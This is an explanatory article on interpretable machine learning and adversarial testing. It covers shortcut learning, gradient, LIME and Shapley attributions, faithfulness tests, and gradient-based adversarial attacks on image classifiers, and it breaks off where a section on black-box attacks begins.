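# Interpretable machine learning and adversarial testing of opaque models

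## Opaque models, explanations and adversarial inputs

Interpretable machine learning is the study of how to find out what a machine-learning model has learned and why it gives particular outputs. Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs on which a model fails. The two fields developed largely separately, with interpretability drawing people who wanted to trust or contest a model's decisions and adversarial testing drawing people who worried about its security. Both face the problem that engineers can build a model that labels photographs or writes program code to a high standard without being able to say how it does so, because an optimisation procedure found the rule and nobody wrote it down.

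### A network as a function

Most of the models discussed here are neural networks, which are functions that map numbers to numbers. An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and outputs one score per class. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), converts them into lists of numbers, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An input feature is any part of the input that someone could vary, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table.

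The function is a chain of layers. A simple layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and replaces negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they feed the next layer. Activations change with each input, but the weights and constants, which are the model's parameters, stay fixed once training ends.

Training sets the parameters. For each training example, a loss function turns the model's scores and the right answer into a single number. This number is large when the model gives the right answer little probability, and is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. The training program moves each parameter slightly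 in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats this many times.

Gradients can be taken with respect to a model's inputs as well as its parameters. With the parameters fixed, the gradient of a score with respect to an image's pixels measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Many methods for explaining predictions start from this gradient, as do many methods for finding adversarial inputs that change them.

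### What makes a model opaque

An opaque model is one whose computation people cannot understand by reading its parameters. A model can be opaque even when its parameters are public. The largest published version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, has 340 million parameters, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Anyone can download these parameters, but reading them would not explain how the model works.

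Size is only part of what makes these models opaque. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, so each weight is the amount the score changes when its input rises by one, whatever the other inputs are. If a single layer with the zeroing step is placed between the inputs and the score, no weight has that meaning any more, because a unit at zero passes nothing on, and whether it is at zero depends on all of its inputs together.

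Opacity is different from lack of access. White-box access lets a person inspect a model's parameters and activations, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Developers have white-box access to their own models, but the models are still opaque to them.

"Explanation" has two meanings here. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks from the standpoint of interpretability, distinguishes feature-level interpretation, which looks for the input features that mattered most to one prediction, from model-level interpretation, which examines what the model's components do. "The pixels around the wheels raised the score for *bus*" explains one prediction. An explanation of this kind that gives each input feature a score is called an attribution. "This part of the twelfth layer responds to wheels" explains an internal part of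 the model. Someone can have either kind of explanation without the other. A map of important pixels shows where the evidence was but not which property of those pixels mattered, and a wheel detector somewhere in the network may not have affected the prediction for this particular picture.

Researchers often try to explain combinations of a network's units rather than single units. A layer with 768 activations represents each input as a list of 768 numbers, which is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is also a list of 768 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products measures how far the input lies along the direction. A learned feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers usually treat it as a direction along which inputs with the property score high. A layer can hold more learned features than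 it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

To find the direction for a chosen property with a linear probe, researchers collect activations for many inputs for which the property's value is known, then fit the direction whose readings come closest to those values. A sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose a property in advance. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few learned features out of many, and researchers look at the inputs on which each feature is active to work out what it represents. A probe can show that activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses that information. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that when several different properties can be predicted from the same activations, probes cannot identify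 which of them the model uses.

### What test accuracy leaves open

A model that scores well is still worth examining, because its score doesn't show which rule it has learned. The usual evidence that a model has learned its task is its accuracy on test data, examples that the developers held back from training but drew at random from the same source. Two rules that agree on all of those examples get the same accuracy, even if they disagree on every other input.

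In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network, as a toy example, to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules would classify these images correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels or position. Nothing in the data favoured shape, although it seems the obvious rule to a person. The ordinary test images had the same regularities, so accuracy on them could not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned position, and when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. Position was a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data but not on the task the model's makers intended.

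The same thing happens on real tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT a hundred times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All hundred runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A model that accepts any sentence whose words all appear in the other one gets every such pair wrong but loses little accuracy on the ordinary test. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work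 by Juneja and colleagues, which found that the runs that handled such sentences and the runs that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss (regions of parameter space where the loss is low). The two groups therefore look like distinct solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier widely used at the time, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. As expected, average accuracy fell on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, to 19.7%, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. This wider spread rules out the simplest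 explanation of such failures, that the training data make every model learn the same bad rule, because all fifty copies should then have shown the same defects.

Vafa and colleagues found a much more extreme case of a model that predicted accurately without appearing to have learned the underlying rule. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on simulated orbits until its predictions of planetary positions on held-out solar systems reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best described its force predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of the formulas made physical sense.

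The set-up may be partly to blame. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, observed that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that neighbouring positions started out as unrelated symbols. Networks that took in continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training, learned something much cleaner, and what they learned depended on how many past positions they were given. With the last 100 positions, a network learned roughly Kepler's rule, and probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it learned roughly Newton's rule, and probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

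For a single planet orbiting a sun, Newton's law and a fixed ellipse give the same path. The long-memory networks, which fitted the curve, predicted somewhat more accurately, so anyone who chose between the networks by test error would have picked the one that represented force less well. If a third body pulled on the planet, the two rules would give different paths, because only Newton's law covers that case. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would perform better in unfamiliar situations like this.

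### Three kinds of edge case

Rules that agree on the test data give different outputs on edge cases. These are unusual inputs, natural or constructed, that the training data cover thinly or not at all. There are three kinds of edge cases, and people find them in different ways.

An adversarial input is one that someone builds or selects to make a model fail, and a perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial one. Tiny perturbations change many of the input's features by very small amounts. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, so they discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not change its answer because of a difference smaller than that. Adversarial inputs of this kind almost never occur by chance; someone has to compute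 them.

Rare natural inputs do not have to be constructed; they occur in the world but happened to be missing from the training data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models were again identical except for randomness, this time at the start of the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera. The models' accuracy varied more on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set, and two models whose predicted probabilities had been almost equally reliable on the four familiar types differed in reliability on the fifth. Researchers have also collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) takes such images as a sign that networks may rely on background or texture instead of the object.

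Models can also fail on unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, such as a cow on a beach, even though cows and beaches are both common in training data. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave a commercial labelling service a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it returned the label "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included water and seashore but no animal. Because a few photographs cannot measure the size of the problem, they also ran a controlled test with camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A classifier trained on ten sites had an error of 19.06% on new pictures from those sites and 41.04% on pictures of the same species from other sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal cut both errors by more than half (to 8.14% and 19.56%) but slightly increased the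 ratio between them. Background clutter therefore probably does not explain the whole gap, since lighting and camera type also change from site to site. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *WildIng* (2026), a method for recognising wildlife across regions, uses Beery and colleagues' images as one of its two test sets. McCoy and colleagues' swapped sentences are another example of unfamiliar combinations, since every word in them is common.

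These categories can overlap. For example, ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, could count as rare natural inputs or as unfamiliar combinations. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty classifiers averaged 25.9% accuracy on it. Any two of them disagreed on about 51% of its images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

When a classifier fails to recognize a cow at the seaside, the failure at least suggests what the classifier had been relying on. Looking at the image usually gives no such clue when a tiny perturbation causes the failure. The easiest way to see where this second kind of failure comes from is to work through a model with no hidden layers.

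### One gradient, two uses

Take a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀,

where every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. This model is not opaque. The product wᵢxᵢ is what input i contributed to the score, and the 1,000 products add up to the score exactly. As explanations go, that is as good as it gets.

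Suppose an input scores +2, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts into an 88% probability of class A. An attacker wants to flip the answer and may change each of the 1,000 numbers by at most 0.05. The attacker lowers every number whose weight is positive and raises every number whose weight is negative, each by 0.05. Each change reduces the score by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so all 1,000 reduce it by 5, to −3. The probability of class A is then below 5%.

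Goodfellow and colleagues give the general form. With n inputs, weights of average size m, and a limit of ε on the change to each input, adding the perturbation ε·sign(w) raises the score by εmn, and subtracting it lowers the score by the same amount. The effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed. With ten inputs, the same attack would have moved the score by 0.05.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If a coin toss decides the direction of the change to each input, the expected shift is zero and a typical shift is about 0.16 (0.005 times the square root of 1,000), roughly thirty times smaller than the shift from the attack. A developer could therefore add random noise to a large number of test images and never find the failure.

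Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. People can see a change of that size but still read the digits easily. The pattern of changes follows the signs of the model's weights and has no apparent connection to 3s or 7s. This model was completely open to inspection, so opacity does not cause such failures, though it makes them harder to foresee.

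In the linear model the slope of the score with respect to input i is wᵢ, so the weights are the gradient. For a network, Liu and colleagues spell out the same connection. Close to a given input x₀, the probability f that the network assigns to a class is roughly

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + g · (x − x₀),

where g is the gradient of f with respect to the input. Read the large entries of g as the input features that mattered, and that is an explanation. Move the input in the direction −g, and that is an attack. Going through the loss changes nothing essential: when the loss is minus the logarithm of f, its gradient with respect to the input is −g/f(x₀), which points the same way as −g. The step that raises the loss fastest and the map of important pixels come out of one computation.

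The formula is exact at any distance for the linear score, but for a network it holds only near x₀. Both the attack and the explanation rely on it. The attacker can check whether it held by running the model on the changed input, while the reader of the explanation has no equally direct check.

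## Attributing a prediction to parts of the input

The gradient describes only the effects of tiny changes to the input, but people usually want to know about large ones, such as whether the classifier would still have predicted *bus* without the wheels. Integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values measure the effects of larger changes. All three require someone to choose what an input looks like when part of it is missing, and a different choice can give a different explanation of the same prediction.

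### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned the gradient into a picture. For a class c and an image I₀, they computed

w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀,

where S_c(I) is the network's score for class c. The importance of a pixel is the absolute value of its entry in w. A pixel in a colour image has three entries, and the largest absolute value counts.

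The computation takes very little compute because it needs only a single backward pass through the network, like the one that produces the slopes during training. It requires white-box access. Because the map uses absolute values, it does not distinguish pixels that would raise the score from pixels that would lower it.

The researchers combined these maps with a colour-segmentation program and entered the result in the 2013 ImageNet contest for locating objects. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which, unlike their system, had learned from labelled object positions. The bright pixels therefore tend to lie on the object, but this doesn't show that those pixels produced the score.

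The gradient can also miss an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with one input,

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient gives x no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Large networks flatten out in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) reports that when a photograph was faded in from a blank image, the network's output for the correct class climbed early and then barely moved, so the gradient at the finished photograph describes only the flat part.

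### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to add up gradients along the whole way from a blank input to the real one. The blank input x′ is called the baseline, and for images they used a black picture. The credit for input feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (all baseline) to 1 (all input). In practice, a program makes a series of blends between the two, takes the gradient at each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies each average by how far that feature moved. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the way to x = 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, the feature moved by 2, and so x gets a credit of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

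The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. If the computed sum misses this difference, the user took too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. The method therefore takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as the plain gradient, and it needs the same white-box access.

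Attribution has helped researchers find real defects in models. A model that sorted questions by the type of answer they called for had learned to treat the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a network for screening drug molecules, several atoms got identical credit although they were bonded to different neighbours. This suggested a defect, and the researchers confirmed it by inspecting the architecture, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

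The theoretical case for integrated gradients is that no other method satisfies certain reasonable-sounding rules, such as giving equal credit to two interchangeable inputs with equal values. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four sets of rules that only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of attribution methods. These results don't help users choose a baseline, because the rules, including completeness, hold for any baseline.

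### LIME

Many users cannot use gradients, either because they have only black-box access or because their model, such as a collection of decision trees, has no useful gradients. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to work with any classifier a user can run.

LIME starts by dividing the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A program then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed. (For an image, "removed" means greyed out.) It runs the model on every copy and records the output f(z). Each copy z gets a weight according to how close it is to the original x,

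π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, the program fits a linear model g that predicts the outputs from a list z′ of ones and zeros recording which parts are present. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

while using at most K parts, so that the result is short enough to read. The coefficients are the explanation.

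Most of the computing time goes to running the model. In 2016, explaining one prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Some rules also can't be expressed as a list of parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they already knew. They trained simple models that used at most ten words from any one product review, and LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but weaker evidence that it works on a network whose output depends on complicated combinations of inputs.

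LIME also exposed a shortcut in a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the explanation of one of its predictions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. A version trained after the researchers removed many such words was less accurate on the newsgroup test (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

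### Huskies, wolves and snow

The best-known experiment in the same paper tested whether explanations help people notice a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built one by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

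The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the algorithm labeled one husky on snow as a wolf and one wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the students the same pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced the prediction, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

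After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

The second change is large, but there was no comparison group. Every student saw the predictions without explanations first and with them second, so some might have spotted the snow just by looking at the ten pictures twice. Most also distrusted the model from the start. The flaw was easy for LIME to expose, since snow fills whole patches of a picture and people recognise it at once. Later benchmarks with planted flaws are a harder test.

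### Shapley values

LIME's users have to choose the distance, the width σ and the number of parts K, and the method gives no rule for choosing them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed replacing these choices with a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the input features as the members and the model's output as the group's earnings.

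Suppose a loan model outputs 0.2 when given neither an applicant's income nor their debt, 0.5 when given only income, 0.3 when given only debt, and 0.8 when given both. The share of the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 that is due to income depends on which fact is added first, so the Shapley rule averages income's contribution over both orders.

| Order | Credit to income | Credit to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
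| Debt, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The credits sum to the full rise of 0.6. On their own, income adds 0.3 and debt adds 0.1, so the other 0.2 comes only from having both, and the rule splits it equally between them. The credits don't show this joint effect, because a model in which income always added 0.4 and debt always added 0.2 would get the same explanation.

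For M features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that, like LIME's, are a starting value plus a credit for each feature present. They showed that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

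- The starting value and the credits add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is absent gets no credit.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall.

They also showed that LIME's regression gives Shapley values if a copy with s of the M parts present gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts out of M. The weight is infinite for the copies with nothing and with everything, so the fit has to match the model exactly there. In the loan example, it must start at 0.2 and reach 0.8. The two copies with one fact each have equal weight, and the best fit misses both by the same amount, which gives 0.4 and 0.2 again.

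Black-box access is enough, but the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. Ten features form 1,024 sets and thirty form over a billion, so programs run the model on a sample of sets and estimate the rest. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples for one experiment on small images of digits.

The Shapley rule and integrated gradients can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley rule assigns half to each, because the output rises only when the last input is switched from its baseline value, and each input is last in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves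 called the preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

### What counts as missing

The four outputs in the loan example were given, but a real loan model needs numbers for both income and debt. Someone has to choose a number for debt before the model can produce an output "with income only".

Suppose this applicant has no debts, and the four outputs came from filling the empty slots with other applicants' values and averaging the results. A developer might instead enter zero for a missing debt value. Then "income only" is the same input as "both", with an output of 0.8, and "neither" is the same as "debt only", with an output of 0.3. Income is now credited with 0.5, and being free of debt no longer gets any credit, even though the model and the applicant have not changed.

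Integrated gradients have the same weakness, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is zero, a fatal level. With an all-zero baseline, blood sugar gets no credit for a prediction of high risk. Similarly, the black parts of a killer whale get no credit with a black baseline. The article also tries blurred images, random noise and averages over training images, and finds no best choice. A blurred baseline, for example, favours fine detail, since a smooth region hardly changes when it is blurred.

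The contributions of the linear classifier's 1,000 inputs also depend on the baseline. The products wᵢxᵢ are contributions relative to an input of zero. Relative to the average input, they become wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), assuming the features are independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that zero can be an arbitrary point on a scale. If the baseline is the average instead, height contributes zero for a person of average height.

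Averaging over real data also requires choosing whose data to use. To fill in a missing debt, a program can draw debts from all applicants, or only from applicants with the same income. Drawing from all applicants creates combinations of income and debt that rarely occur, so the explanation depends partly on how the model handles unusual inputs, which an attacker can exploit. Drawing only from similar applicants avoids this but can give credit to features that the model never uses.

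*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how a feature can get credit for a prediction even when the model ignores it. In one example, the model outputs y² and ignores a second feature, x. In the data, x = 5 occurs only together with y = 5, which is very rare, and otherwise y is 1 or 2 with equal frequency, so the average output is about 2.5. Learning that x is 5 reveals that y is 5, which raises the expected output to 25, just as learning y would. The two features therefore share the rise of about 22.5 equally. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of ten features, the other seven also got credit.

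An auditor who saw such credit for sex or age could wrongly conclude that a model used them. Someone who wanted to know which facts about a person predict the output might not mind, because x does predict it. But for finding out what a model has learned, credit for an unused feature is an error. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging over similar cases, although some of their estimation methods treat the features as independent, which amounts to drawing values from everyone. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes averaging over similar cases as the standard and notes that the distribution it needs is usually unknown. If a program estimates that distribution from exact matches in the training data, and nobody else shares any of a person's values, all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*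 (2025) lists a third option, filling in values according to the causal relationships among the features, which requires knowing those relationships.

### Testing whether attributions are faithful

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model used. How sensible an attribution map looks is a poor test of faithfulness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of digits in which the brightness of the top left corner revealed the label, and the network relied heavily on that corner. A simple edge detector, which ignores the network, produces a map that traces the digit and looks far more sensible than a correct one.

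A common alternative is the deletion test, which replaces the pixels with the highest scores and measures how fast the model's output falls. The tester must again choose what to substitute for the missing pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the replacement.

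They proved that this happens even for a linear model. Setting an input to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, so methods that rank inputs by wᵢxᵢ, such as integrated gradients, perform best. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by half of wᵢ on average, so the plain gradient performs best. The reverse test, which starts from an empty image and adds the important pixels, gave steadier rankings, but 80% of the methods' scores came from images that were still far from anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues proposed computing a special blank image for each model, which helped but did not solve the problem.

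For language models, researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use many of the same methods. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared the plain gradient, the gradient times the input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit back layer by layer relative to a reference input. They also compared two methods specific to this kind of network: attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, and value zeroing, which sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. They ran these methods on Llama and Mistral, two families of models with published parameters.

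Huang and Chan found a fault in an existing test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and then measures how far the prediction has moved. A method whose scores average 0.8 keeps four times as much text as one whose scores average 0.2, and can look better for that reason alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected share of the text. After that, their own method, which combines gradients with attention, did well when the test removed high-scoring words, but no method was best overall when the test kept those words instead.

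In a long answer, a word in the prompt can influence the final answer through text that the model wrote in between. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through that text. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat attributing the answer directly in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The consistency is impressive, but the researchers were testing their own method, and their tests again altered the input.

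Users with only black-box access have to change the input text and watch the output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares several methods this way, including a version of LIME. Deleting the sentences the methods picked out had a limited effect, because a model can often write plausible text from memory. A small effect therefore does not prove that the deleted sentence had no influence on the original output.

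*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that existing methods fail in one of two ways. Gradients do not predict the effect of removing a whole word, and removing words produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. The paper proposes calling an attribution faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input, and only if the model was trained on inputs changed in those ways. Developers can meet this condition by hiding words while training a new model, but the proposal is of little use to someone studying an existing one.

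Researchers can also ask a language model which information it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) has models end each answer with a line listing the supplied pieces of information they relied on. The paper counts omissions, where an unlisted piece influenced the answer, and false attributions, where a listed piece had no influence. Both counts require knowing what influenced the answer, so the list needs the same kind of independent check as a map of important pixels.

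## Searching for inputs that make a model fail

Attribution starts from a prediction that a model has already made. An adversarial search looks for inputs on which the prediction would be wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this search as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here x is an ordinary input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, δ is the perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. L is the training loss, which the attacker tries to raise by changing the input but not the parameters.

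If the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, a loss below about 0.69 means that this probability is above one half, so the classifier is right. If the loss stays below 0.69 for every perturbation in S, no allowed change to x can make the classifier fail.

For images, S usually contains every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε. A limit on the total change would instead let a few pixels change a lot. Mądry and colleagues used the per-pixel limit as a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person" and called for better substitutes. In their survey, Liu and colleagues also describe attacks that replace one region of the picture with a pattern, such as a printed glasses frame, and attacks that search for a single perturbation that works on most inputs. Some attackers search only among pictures that an image generator can produce.

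An attacker who wants a particular wrong label raises that label's probability instead of raising the loss on the correct label. An attacker can also look for the smallest change to the input that produces the wrong label.

The choice of method depends on the allowed changes and on what the attacker can observe.

| Allowed changes | What the attacker can observe | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by at most ε | Gradients | Sign attack, projected gradient descent |
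| Each pixel by at most ε | Outputs only | Estimated gradients, random trials, substitute models |
| A few characters or words | Gradients | HotFlip |
| Any disturbances the simulator can produce, with probable ones preferred | Outputs of a simulator | Adaptive stress testing |

### One step along the gradient

The attack on the 1,000-input linear classifier moved every input by the full allowed amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. For a network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

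δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass, but for a network it gives the worst allowed perturbation only if the slopes keep their signs over the whole distance ε.

In their best-known example, the researchers added a perturbation with ε = 0.007 to a photograph of a panda, and the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon". This ε is the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, on the scale GoogLeNet uses for its inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example.

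The method also worked on whole test sets. On handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. On small colour photographs, with ε = 0.1, a network misclassified 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6%. A user who relied on the model's confidence to catch these errors would have missed most of them.

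*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the sign attack was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible perturbation. The attack can also miss failures well within the limit. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the loss until the change reaches 0.1, then lowers it. With a limit of ε = 0.3, the sign attack changes the pixel by the full 0.3, where the loss may be lower than at the start.

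### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent avoids the long jump by taking many short steps and computing a new gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the nearest allowed value. The search usually begins at a random point in the allowed set, and an attacker can repeat it from other points and keep the best result. (The loss goes up, despite the word "descent", because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

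For small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, in steps of 2. A pixel that starts at its original value and keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Later steps can still move it back, because the slope at that pixel can change sign as the other pixels change.

They tested the attack on networks they had trained on adversarial inputs to make them more robust. With ε = 0.3, the sign attack alone had cut an ordinary handwritten-digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The specially trained networks did much better, but their accuracy still depended on how hard the attacker searched.

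| Attack | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Sign attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 steps, best of 20 starts | 89.3% | – |

Someone who tested the photograph network only with the sign attack would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

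Mądry and colleagues tested whether a still longer search would bring the numbers down much further by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their searches could have missed isolated points with a much higher loss.

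### Queries alone

An attacker with only black-box access has no gradient to follow. Mądry and colleagues call attacks under this condition "zero order".

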